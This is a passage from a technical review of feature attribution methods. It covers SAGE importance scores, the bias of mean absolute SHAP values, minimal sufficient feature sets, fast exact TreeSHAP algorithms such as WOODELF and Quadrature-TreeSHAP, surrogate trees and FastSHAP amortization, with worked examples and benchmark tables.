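Consider the product model $x_1 x_2$ on its four points, with the same points as background and $x_1 x_2$ as the true outcome. When neither feature is known, the average prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. Knowing one feature changes neither value, but knowing both features reduces the error to 0. Each feature therefore reduces the error by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is the average, ½.

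Many older methods use only one of these cases. Removing one feature at a time from the full model would give each feature a score of 1, twice its fair share of the total, while testing each feature on its own would give both a score of 0. SAGE averages over all the orders in which the features can be added.

SAGE values are also averages of local explanations. For one data point, let $w_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\emptyset, y) - \ell(f_S(x), y)$, so that $w(S)$ is the average of $w_{x,y}(S)$ over the dataset. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum, and its weights $p_S$ are the same for every data point. The average can therefore move outside the sum:

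$$\phi_i(w) = \sum_{S} p_S\, \mathbb{E}\big[w_{x,y}(S \cup \{i\}) - w_{x,y}(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{S} p_S \big(w_{x,y}(S \cup \{i\}) - w_{x,y}(S)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_i(w_{x,y})\big].$$

The last expression is the average SHAP value of the loss. An analyst could compute it by explaining the loss at every point and averaging the results, but SAGE gets the same number without doing so.

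### The sampling algorithm

1. Draw a random data point $(x, y)$ and a random order of the features. Start from the loss of the average prediction.
2. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still missing from $m$ background rows, and average the model's outputs.
3. Compute the loss of this average prediction, and credit the feature with the drop from the previous loss.
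4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the features are known.
5. Start again with a new point and a new order. Each feature's score is its average credit over all the rounds.

One round takes $d \times m$ queries for $d$ features and $m$ background rows. If the bank's model has 20 features and the analyst uses 100 background rows, a round takes 2,000 queries, compared with the 200,000 Kernel SHAP needed for each application.

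Every round is an independent draw, so the standard error of feature $i$ after $R$ rounds is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{R}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its credit between rounds. The algorithm estimates $\sigma_i$ as it runs and reports a 95% confidence interval of about two standard errors on either side of the score. It stops when the largest standard error falls below a fraction $t$ of the range of the scores:

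$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{R}} < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\big).$$

Suppose the bank's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and $t$ is 0.01. The algorithm stops at a standard error of 0.005, which takes 40,000 rounds if the largest $\sigma_i$ is 1. That is 80 million queries, or 80 seconds at a million queries a second. The stopping rule depends on the largest scores, like the adaptive sampling rule in the Oracle patent application, so it can stop before it has separated two features whose scores differ by 0.002.

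The confidence intervals cover the noise from drawing points and orders, but not the error from the background rows. Covert and colleagues used a fixed set of 512 rows in several of their experiments. With a fixed set, running more rounds only brings the estimate closer to the answer for those rows. Using few rows also inflates the squared error. If the model's outputs have variance $s^2$ across the background rows, their average over $m$ rows has variance $s^2/m$, which raises the squared error by $s^2/m$ on average. With a variance of 1 and 20 rows, the excess is 0.05. Part of this excess cancels in SAGE, because each credit is the difference between two losses.

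*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) removes the excess by splitting the draws into two halves, with averages $a$ and $b$, and replacing the squared error with $(y - a)(y - b)$. The errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent, so this product is right on average even with few draws. The paper applies this to a version of SAGE that uses the model's full output in place of $y$ and draws missing features conditional on the known ones. In a simulation with five features and 500 points, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time. The simulation was favourable because the method assumed the right form of dependence between the features.

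*xplainfi* (2026) describes a current R package that computes SAGE values. According to Gnasso, its developers chose not to present SAGE's own intervals as statistical inference, because nobody had established how often those intervals contain the true value.

### Why one sample per point is enough

Each sample of a feature's credit equals the true value at that data point plus noise from the random order. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true values between points, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise within a point. With $n$ points and $K$ samples at each, the variance of the average is

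$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}.$$

The second term depends only on the total number of samples, $nK$, so spreading a fixed total over more points shrinks the first term without changing the second. The table shows this for 10,000 samples, with a variance of 1 between points and 100 within them.

| Points | Samples per point | Variance of the average | Typical error of the average | Typical error of each local value |
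|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.10 | 10 |

The last row gives the most accurate average, but its local values are useless. To match that accuracy with 1,000 samples at every point, an analyst would need 109 points, or 109,000 samples, about 11 times as many as the last row uses. In general, this ratio is $(K\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$. If the variance within points were 1 instead of 100, the ratio would be about 500. It can approach $K$ but not exceed it.

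Covert and colleagues measured how many model evaluations SAGE saves compared with averaging local explanations. They ran SAGE for different numbers of rounds and compared the results with the values from a long run. To test averaging, they worked out how many samples a local explanation needs to converge with $t = 0.01$, computed many explanations of that quality, and averaged different numbers of them. Both approaches eventually reached the same values, but averaging took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

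They acknowledge that a looser convergence rule for the local explanations would make the comparison more favourable to SHAP. With one sample per explanation, the two approaches are essentially the same. The ratio is large because the extra computation produces usable local explanations as well as the average, which is worthwhile if someone is going to read them. They also remark that the ratio roughly matches the size of the dataset. By the formula above, it should depend on the number of samples per explanation instead, because an analyst can average the explanations of a sample of points.

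### Why absolute values break the shortcut

In the earlier example of sampled SHAP values, noise gave a useless feature a positive mean absolute score, and explaining more points did not remove it. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ around a true value of 0, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{noise}| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s.$$

With one sample per point and the noise in the table above, a useless feature would get a score of about 8. With 1,000 samples per point, it would still get 0.25. The bias shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the analyst still needs many queries at each point.

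Noise inflates the scores of features with large attributions much less. If the true value is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, few estimates have the wrong sign, and their average absolute value is 1.01. Noise therefore raises low scores most, which makes unimportant features look closer to important ones. It can also change the ranking if some features have noisier estimates than others.

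Mean squared SHAP values, the other common global summary according to Whitehouse and colleagues, have a similar bias, but it is easier to remove. The product of two independent estimates for the same point equals the squared true value on average, so two samples per point are enough to avoid the bias. But the products are very noisy. If the estimates for each point have a standard deviation of 10, each product would have a standard deviation of at least 100, and averaging over 10,000 points would still leave a standard error of about 1.

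No such formula exists for the absolute value when the noise is normal. The expected value of any formula based on a few noisy estimates changes smoothly as the true value passes through zero, but the absolute value has a sharp corner there. Whitehouse and colleagues smooth out this corner with a curve based on the hyperbolic tangent.

### What each score measures

SAGE and the mean absolute SHAP value would often differ even with unlimited computing. They differ, for example, when a model adds up three independent features, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, but the true outcome is $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_3$.

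| Feature | Effect on the outcome | Effect in the model | Mean absolute SHAP value | SAGE value (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $x_3$ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three features move the output equally, so they have the same mean absolute SHAP value. Only $x_1$ has a positive SAGE value, because only $x_1$ improves the predictions. The model has learned a false effect for $x_2$, which makes them worse. For $x_3$, it has learned the right direction but doubled the effect, so the gain and the harm from that feature cancel exactly. The SAGE values add up to 0 because the model is no more accurate than always predicting the average.

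Negative scores make SAGE useful for monitoring. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a bank's marketing call data and then corrupted one feature at a time in the test data. They shifted the month by one, or recorded the length of calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Each time, the corrupted feature's SAGE value differed visibly from its value on clean data, which pointed to the cause of the drop in accuracy.

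The score for $x_3$ shows the danger of relying on SAGE alone. If $x_3$ were gender, an auditor would want to know that the model uses it heavily, whether or not this improves accuracy. The mean absolute SHAP value would show this, and it can be computed without true outcomes, which a bank may not have for recent loans.

An analyst can get similar information from SAGE by using the model's own output in place of the true outcome. With squared error, each feature's score then measures how much of the variation in the output it accounts for, and all three features score 1. The score is still a plain average over points, so one sample per point is enough. It gives large effects more weight than the mean absolute value does. In an additive model with independent features, an effect of size 10 for one person in a hundred would score about 100 times as much as an effect of size 0.1 for everyone,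 although their mean absolute values are equal.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE by drawing missing features conditional on the known ones, but their algorithm draws them from the whole dataset, which is much easier. As with SHAP values, only the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that such a score does not measure what the feature contributes to the model.

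To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether a subset's total score predicted its model's performance. SAGE was the best or nearly the best method on all five datasets, but its lead over a permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and measures the rise in loss, was tiny. On the bank data, for example, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for the permutation test, and on handwritten digits it was 0.487 and 0.486. The comparison left out the mean absolute SHAP value. The results support SAGE as a measure of predictive power, but an analyst with little computing time could start with the permutation test.

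### Solving a regression in small batches

Besides averaging credits, an analyst can estimate SAGE values by regression, as Kernel SHAP does for a single point. The regression predicts $w(S)$ from which features are in $S$, and its coefficients are the scores. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) solves this regression in small batches. Each round draws about ten coalitions per feature and up to 512 data points, estimates the loss for each coalition, and fits the regression with a small penalty on large updates. It then blends the result with the previous estimate. A "stable" version also corrects for the starting value and skips unusually noisy batches.

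They compared the running times with SAGE's, averaged over 100 runs, with the same convergence threshold for every method.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | SIM-Shapley | Stable version | Time saved by stable version | Correlation of stable version with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 12 | 21.7 s | 8.0 s | 7.6 s | 65% | 0.997 |
| Credit | 20 | 61.4 s | 23.9 s | 17.6 s | 71% | 0.968 |
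| Bank marketing | 16 | 171.4 s | 46.4 s | 37.2 s | 78% | 0.952 |
| Airbnb listings | 15 | 32.8 s | 7.1 s | 4.9 s | 85% | 0.966 |

At the same threshold, SIM-Shapley may stop with a larger error than SAGE, which would account for some of the speedup. At the settings in these tests, the convergence formula of Fan and colleagues implies that each round carries over only about 2% of the previous round's error. Convergence is therefore fast in theory, but the estimate is little more than a fresh regression on the latest batch, with that batch's noise. Their stopping rule divides the variance of the successive estimates by the number of rounds. That would suit the average of all the estimates, but the published algorithm returns the last one.

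Their test on emergency department records is another reason for caution. For a network that predicts death in hospital from 56 features, SIM-Shapley and SAGE shared only three of their top ten. The stable version of SIM-Shapley shared four with SAGE, and age was the only feature in all three lists. An emergency physician found the top features from both versions of SIM-Shapley plausible, but lists this different can't all be the correct top ten. Many of the scores may be nearly equal, in which case no fast method would order them reliably.

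### Sets of features that are enough

An analyst can't tell from a ranking how many features are needed to determine the model's decisions. Other researchers search directly for a set of features that is enough, and a global explanation of this kind can be provably easier to compute than a local one.

A set of features is sufficient for an input if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same model decision, whatever values the other features take. It is like an Anchor rule with 100% precision. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both a high income and low debt. For an applicant with all three, the guarantor alone is sufficient, and so are income and debt together. A globally sufficient set must be sufficient for every possible applicant, so here it must contain all three features.

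Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that every model has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features. A set is globally sufficient if changing the features outside it never changes the model's decision, and minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that property. If two sets are globally sufficient, their overlap is too, because every feature outside the overlap is outside at least one of the sets, so all of them can be changed in two steps that each preserve the decision. A program can therefore drop features one at a time, in any order, and always reach the same set. A single input, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, and finding the smallest may require searching through them.

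Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set for models with yes/no features.

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. The class coNP contains questions such as whether every assignment satisfies a formula, and $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions such as whether some choice works against every possible response. Most computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder than NP and coNP. For a neural network, computing the global set takes about one call per feature to a program that verifies networks, although each call can be slow.

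The pattern is reversed for linear classifiers, where explaining one decision is easier than explaining the whole model. For one input, each feature's contribution is known, so a program can select the features with the largest contributions until the rest cannot change the decision. For all inputs, it must check whether any combination of the other features brings the total close enough to the threshold for a given feature to matter. This is as hard as deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a target.

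The advantage also depends on the question. Counting the share of inputs on which a given set of features preserves the decision is #P-complete for both linear classifiers and neural networks, whether the explanation is local or global. These results therefore don't imply that global Shapley values are easier to compute exactly than local ones.

### Sets that are nearly always enough

If the decision must never change, the global set has to include even a feature that matters for only one applicant in a million, and it may end up containing nearly every feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the features outside the set vary. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

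Averaging over inputs makes the score better behaved as features are added. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and unknown features are set by fair coin tosses. The output at $(0, 1)$ is 1, and with no features known, a random input gives the same output 75% of the time. Knowing that $x_1$ is 0 lowers this to 50%, so adding a feature makes the local explanation worse. The average over all inputs rises with each added feature, from 62.5% with none known to 75% with $x_1$ known and 100% with both.

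Adding a feature never lowers the global average. Knowing some features sorts the inputs into groups, and if a share $p$ of a group has output 1, two random members have the same output with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Splitting a group into smaller ones cannot lower the average of this quantity, because it is convex in $p$. If removing any single feature from the set would bring the global average below $\delta$, removing several would too. A program that removes one feature at a time therefore ends with a minimal set. For a single input, the program can stop at a set that isn't minimal, because removing two features together may be allowed when removing either one alone is not.

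The speed results hold under specific conditions:

- **Decision trees with independent features.** A program can find a minimal global set in polynomial time, while finding a minimal local set is NP-hard.
- **Neural networks and tree ensembles with a stored dataset.** The same contrast holds when the probabilities are shares of the rows in a finite dataset. The global result extends to any model that is fast to query.
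- **The smallest set, with a stored dataset and independent features.** For neural networks and tree ensembles, a greedy program finds a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. The factor depends on the dataset and on how strongly the features interact. For local sets, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P equals NP.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object to relying on a stored dataset. With many features, the rows cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a set of features that works for those rows may miss how the model combines features elsewhere. In an extreme case, a column of customer numbers, each row is the only one with its value, so the column preserves the decision 100% of the time even if the model ignores it.

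Their method assumes instead that the features are independent and that every value has some chance of occurring, so every combination of values is possible. It looks for the best set of at most $k$ features. It writes the model's output, coded as −1 or 1, as a sum of terms that each involve a few features, and queries the model to find the terms with large coefficients. The probability that a set $A$ preserves the decision is $(1 + W_A)/2$, where $W_A$ is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in $A$. The method can then drop features with little weight and compare the remaining sets without further queries. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows quickly with $k$.

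The tests mainly compared the new method with a greedy one that adds one feature at a time. The greedy method fails on a parity function, whose output depends on whether an even number of certain features are on, because no relevant feature reduces the error until all the others have been added. In a harder version with one misleading feature, the greedy method picked that feature and stopped in 28 of 30 runs with $k$ of 3 or more, leaving an error of 25%. The new method made no error in its 40 runs. These examples are stronger evidence against adding features than against removing them. Removal would find the features of a plain parity function, since dropping an irrelevant feature leaves the error unchanged and dropping a relevant one raises it to 50%.

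On nine real datasets, with neural networks and 8 to 20 features reduced to yes/no values, the gap was much smaller. Koriche and Bounia's method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the greedy method, whose error was never more than 0.018 above the optimum. For sets of five features, their method took 4 to 41 minutes on the datasets with reported times, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second. Their theoretical guarantee was loose in these tests, allowing an error up to 0.35 above the optimum. For most datasets of this size, it would be sensible to try the greedy method first, then the slower one if the analyst suspects that features matter only in combination.

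As with SHAP, assuming independent features gives weight to impossible applicants, and the model's decisions on them can make a set look insufficient.

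## Fast exact attributions for tree models

Sampling coalitions makes sense when an analyst can only query a model, but with a decision tree, a program can use the model's structure directly. The tree applies yes/no tests to the input, such as whether age is below 55, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. The program can compute exact SHAP values from the tests and leaf values without trying every coalition. The same method works for random forests and gradient-boosted models, which average or add up the outputs of many trees.

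### One leaf at a time

If a model's output is the sum of several parts, a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values for the parts. A tree is such a sum because each leaf contributes its number if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. A program can therefore compute SHAP values for each leaf separately, then add them up over leaves and trees. The values for a single leaf are easy to compute because its contribution depends only on the features along its path. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) describes each path as an AND function, since an input must meet all the conditions on the path to reach the leaf.

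Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) work through an example in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* using a leaf with a value of 4. The prediction to explain is for a 35-year-old with a sugar level of 60 and a cholesterol level of 200. The background row has an age of 60, a sugar level of 80 and a cholesterol level of 180.

| Condition on the path | Person meets it | Background row meets it | To reach the leaf |
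|---|---|---|---|
| Age below 55 | Yes | No | Age must be known |
| Sugar at least 75 | No | Yes | Sugar must be missing |
| Cholesterol below 210 | Yes | Yes | Cholesterol makes no difference |

If neither row met a condition, no mixture of the two could reach the leaf, and it would contribute nothing.

The leaf adds 4 to the output exactly when age is known and sugar is missing. If age is added first, the output rises by 4, then falls by 4 when sugar is added. If sugar is added first, neither feature changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 for age, −2 for sugar and 0 for cholesterol.

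In general, suppose a leaf worth $w$ needs $a$ features to be known and $b$ to be missing. In a random order, the leaf contributes at some point only if all $a$ features arrive before any of the $b$, which has probability $1/\binom{a+b}{a}$. The last of the $a$ features to arrive then gets $+w$, and the first of the $b$ features gets $-w$. Each feature in a group is equally likely to be the one that gets the credit, so the SHAP values are

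$$\frac{w}{a\binom{a+b}{a}} \text{ for a feature that must be known}, \qquad \frac{-w}{b\binom{a+b}{a}} \text{ for one that must be missing.}$$

If a leaf has value 2 and is reached only when two features are known and a third is missing, it contributes $\tfrac13$ to the attribution of each known feature and $-\tfrac23$ to that of the missing one. Calculating these contributions takes a few multiplications, regardless of how many features the model has.

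In the worked example, neither the person nor the background row reaches the leaf. The credit comes entirely from a mixture of the two, as it did for $b$ in the model with a switch.

### Path-dependent and background SHAP

Averaging these values over many background rows gives background SHAP, the quantity that Kernel SHAP estimates. TreeSHAP, the main algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2019, uses no background rows. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way, using counts the tree already stores. Researchers call the result path-dependent SHAP.

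TreeSHAP passes through each tree once, tracking the share of coalitions of each size that would reach each node. It has to separate the sizes because the Shapley formula weights them differently. With $d$ features and $T$ trees, each with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the work per explanation falls from about $TLd\,2^d$ steps to $TLD^2$. For 20 features and a depth of 6, $d\,2^d$ is about 21 million, while $D^2$ is 36.

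The stored counts cause a problem because the count at a node covers only the training rows that reached it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem with two trees that make identical predictions. Both output 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, they output 1 when $x_1$ is negative and 2 when it is positive. One tree splits on $x_2$ first, and the other splits on $x_1$ first. In the data, both features are negative in 33% of rows and both are positive in 39%. Only $x_1$ is negative in 27% of rows, and only $x_2$ is negative in 1%.

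For the 27% of rows where only $x_1$ is negative, the attributions are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about $x_2$ first | **−0.490** | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about $x_1$ first | −0.287 | **−0.453** |
| Background SHAP, either tree | **−0.395** | −0.345 |

Part of the difference comes from the case where $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. The first tree splits on $x_1$ only for rows with a positive $x_2$, and 41% of those rows have a negative $x_1$. The second tree splits on $x_1$ at the root, where 60% of rows have a negative $x_1$. The two trees score almost equally on standard splitting criteria, so training could easily produce either one.

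Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values can stay wrong even with unlimited data if the features are correlated. On 96 real datasets, they also split each model into the effects of single features and of combinations, and scored the importance of each effect. On 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent score for at least one leading effect differed by more than 30% from the score computed with the full background data. With 100 background rows, this happened on only nine. When the features are correlated, a random hundred rows is therefore probably a safer shortcut than the stored counts.

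CatBoost, a gradient boosting package, builds symmetric trees, which apply the same test at every node on a level. Each combination of test results has its own leaf, so the leaf counts show how often each combination occurs in the training data. These counts are enough for Filom and colleagues to compute exact background SHAP values for the whole training set. They compute the values once for every leaf and store them, so explaining a new input only requires looking them up.

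### From n × m to n + m

For other trees, background SHAP used to be slow. The 2019 algorithm went through each tree once for every pair of a foreground row and a background row, so its cost grew with $n \times m$. GPUTreeSHAP (2022) moved the work to graphics processors but still handled every pair. In 2023 Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published PLTreeSHAP, which reduced the cost to $n + m$ by preparing the tree and the background data in advance. Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF (2025) achieves the same reduction in this way:

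1. For each leaf, check which conditions on its path each background row meets, and count the rows with each pattern of answers. The leaf in the worked example has three conditions, so there are only eight patterns.
2. For every pattern that a foreground row could have, apply the leaf formula against each background pattern. Average the results using the counts, and store them in a table.
3. For each foreground row, find its pattern at each leaf, look up the attributions and add them up.

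The first step reads the background data once, and the last step reads the foreground data once. The table's size does not depend on the number of rows. In the example, five million background rows become eight counts at the leaf.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested this on a network intrusion dataset with about 3 million foreground rows, 5 million background rows and 127 features. The model had 100 trees of depth 6.

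| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SHAP package | 8 years (estimated) |
| GPUTreeSHAP | 3 months (estimated) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, graphics processor | 16 seconds |

Nobody would actually run the eight-year job. With the package's limit of 100 background rows, it would take about an hour and a half. On an ordinary processor, WOODELF is about 30 times faster than this normal practice, and it uses a background set almost 50,000 times as large.

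Liu and colleagues' timings also show that the SHAP package's running time grows roughly with the product of the foreground and background sizes, while PLTreeSHAP's grows roughly with their sum. When they increased both sets from 1,000 to 8,000 rows, the SHAP package's time rose from 4.9 to 295 seconds, a factor of about 60, and PLTreeSHAP's rose from under 0.2 to 1.3 seconds.

### Deep trees

The table in WOODELF's second step grows quickly with depth. Each condition has three useful cases: only the foreground row meets it, only the background row does, or both do. A path with $D$ conditions therefore has $3^D$ combinations, which is 729 at depth 6 and about 14 million at depth 15.

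*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this factor to $2^D$, or 32,768 at depth 15, although the remaining work includes an extra factor of $D$. If both rows meet a condition, the leaf does not depend on that feature. It is then equivalent to two leaves of the same value, one that requires the feature to be known and one that requires it to be missing, because the feature is always one or the other. The program can therefore add the attributions for those two cases instead of computing this third case separately.

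The methods were timed on a fraud detection dataset with 118,108 foreground rows and 472,432 background rows, using 100 trees and a computer with 50 GB of memory.

| Depth | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 18 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes |
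| 21 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours |

WOODELF-HD was 33 times faster than the next best method at depth 12 and 162 times faster at depth 15. The second figure is less certain because it relies on timing the older methods on a single tree at that depth and scaling up. Trees this deep are common enough to matter. The boosting package LightGBM sets no depth limit by default, and Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost, another boosting package, was around 13. They leave open whether any method can keep the amount of computation at $n + m$ without it growing exponentially with depth.

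Path-dependent SHAP does not have this problem, and recent work has made it faster. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) explains that Linear TreeSHAP reduced the factor $D^2$ to $D$ in 2022, but Linear TreeSHAP is prone to rounding errors. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) averages over orders differently, by treating each feature as if it arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When a feature arrives at time $p$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $p$. In the worked example, age adds 4 if sugar is still missing, so its expected contribution at time $p$ is $4(1-p)$. Averaging this over all times gives 2, as before.

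For any leaf, the expected contribution is a polynomial in $p$, and Gauss–Legendre quadrature can average it exactly from its values at a few chosen points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different features, and on longer paths the error in tests was no larger than rounding error. The work at each node therefore hardly depends on depth. TreeGrad-Ranker uses this calculation for single features, and Quadrature-TreeSHAP extends it to interactions.

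On 12 XGBoost models, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. It also stayed accurate on trees deeper than 32 levels, where TreeSHAP's rounding errors became serious. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports larger speedups of 15 to 30 times over the SHAP package on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep. XGBoost switched to Quadrature-TreeSHAP in June 2026, according to the release notes for version 3.3.0, so many users will get the faster code automatically. Quadrature-TreeSHAP still computes path-dependent values, so two equivalent trees can get different explanations.

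### When sampling is no longer necessary

If the bank's loan model consisted of 100 trees of depth 6, WOODELF could probably explain all one million applications, using the same million as background data, in about a minute, compared with 33 minutes for Kernel SHAP on a sample of 10,000. No rare pattern could then be missing from the explanation matrix. The exact scores would also show whether the score estimated at 0.050 really exceeds the one estimated at 0.048 for this model and dataset, but not whether that order would hold for next year's applicants or after retraining.

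Sampling is still useful for later steps that compare every pair of explanations, such as some clustering methods. On small datasets, preparing the tables can take longer than the calculation they replace, so the SHAP package may be faster.

The attributions are also exact only for the sum of the trees' outputs. In a boosted classifier, this sum is usually the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The attributions therefore add up to a difference in log-odds, and no simple adjustment turns them into exact attributions for the probability. Lundberg and colleagues use an approximation when they explain a transformed output such as the model's loss.

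Interaction values take more time and memory to compute. Nadel and Wettenstein define the interaction between two features as the change in one feature's SHAP value when the other is always known instead of always missing. At the leaf worth 4, age gets 4 if sugar is always missing and 0 if it is always known, so their interaction is −4. With 127 features there are 8,001 pairs, or about 24 billion values for three million rows. Pairs that never share a path have an interaction of zero. On the fraud data, WOODELF-HD took 2.6 hours to compute the interactions for 10,000 rows at depth 18, and it ran out of memory at depth 21.

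### Explaining a tree in place of another model

None of these algorithms works on a neural network, but an analyst can train a tree ensemble to imitate the network, then explain the ensemble exactly. This method needs only one query to the original model per training row. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* cites recent uses of it, including one for time series forecasts.

The attributions then describe the surrogate, so their fidelity to the original model depends on how well the surrogate imitates it. Because SHAP values add up over the parts of a model, the error can be written exactly. If $f$ is the original model and $g$ the surrogate, then

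$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(f - g).$$

If the two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the rows that SHAP creates by mixing foreground and background values, each attribution is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. This is a demanding standard, since guaranteeing the right order for scores of 0.050 and 0.048 would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.0005.

A tree that closely matches a model on real data can still have different SHAP values, because the mixed rows used to compute them may look nothing like real ones. For example, a small tree that splits only on $x_1$ can match the earlier model $f = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$ perfectly on its four data points. Yet the tree's mean absolute SHAP values are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, while the original model's are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The tree's scores may describe the data more sensibly, but they are wrong as SHAP values of the original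 model.

Liu and colleagues warn that fitting a surrogate brings back the difficulties of estimating an unknown function, including its behaviour outside the data. Correlated features can cause further errors if the analyst then uses path-dependent SHAP. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that this method treats the features the tree splits on as independent of the others.

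An analyst can reduce the risk by training the surrogate on mixed rows as well as real ones, and by measuring its error on held-out mixed rows. At a million queries a second, ten million mixed rows would take the bank ten seconds. The analyst can also test the explanations directly by running Kernel SHAP on the original model for 50 applications, which would take another ten seconds, and comparing the results with the surrogate's attributions for the same applications and background rows.

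## Approximating local explanations when many are needed

Most neural networks have no fast, exact explanation method like those for trees, so anyone explaining a million inputs has to use less computation on each one. An analyst can train a second network to predict the attributions, which researchers call amortization because it spreads the computation used in training over many explanations. If only the top few features matter, the analyst can instead loosen the local method's settings and stop early.

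### Training a network to explain

An explainer network takes an input and returns an attribution for every feature in a single pass. The obvious way to train one is to show it many inputs with their exact SHAP values, but computing those values is the expense it is supposed to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train without them. Kernel SHAP solves a separate regression for each point, and FastSHAP turns the same regression into a training loss for the network:

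$$\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(x)\Big)^2,$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the value of coalition $S$ for input $x$ and $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the network's attribution for feature $i$. Each training step draws an input and a coalition, using Kernel SHAP's weights as probabilities, and adjusts the network to reduce this quantity.

In the product model $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with an all-zero background, knowing either feature alone gives a value of 0, so the loss is $\hat\phi_1^2$ for one coalition and $\hat\phi_2^2$ for the other. Because the attributions must add up to 1, the average loss is lowest when both are ½, which are the SHAP values. The loss at that minimum is still above zero.

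FastSHAP can make its attributions add up correctly by dividing any gap equally among the features. If three attributions add up to 0.4 when they should add up to 0.7, each one rises by 0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this step brings the estimates closer to the true values. Because the step always corrects the total, a correct total is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

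On news, census and bankruptcy data, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per point to match a single pass of FastSHAP's explainer, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. By default, FastSHAP also avoids background rows by training another network to predict the model's output when features are missing, which approximates the conditional version of SHAP. FastSHAP had a similar advantage on marketing data when it used background rows.

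Computing exact SHAP values for images was infeasible, so Jethani and colleagues ranked each image's patches by importance and measured how accuracy changed as they removed or kept the top ones. FastSHAP was best at finding patches whose removal reduces accuracy. Kernel SHAP, using the same network to handle missing patches, was better at finding patches that are sufficient for accurate classification on their own, with an average accuracy of 0.86 on the CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 0.78 for FastSHAP.

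### Learning from noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train the explainer more simply. They make a quick, rough estimate of the attributions once for each training point, then fit a network to those estimates by ordinary regression. The network can be more accurate than the estimates it was trained on.

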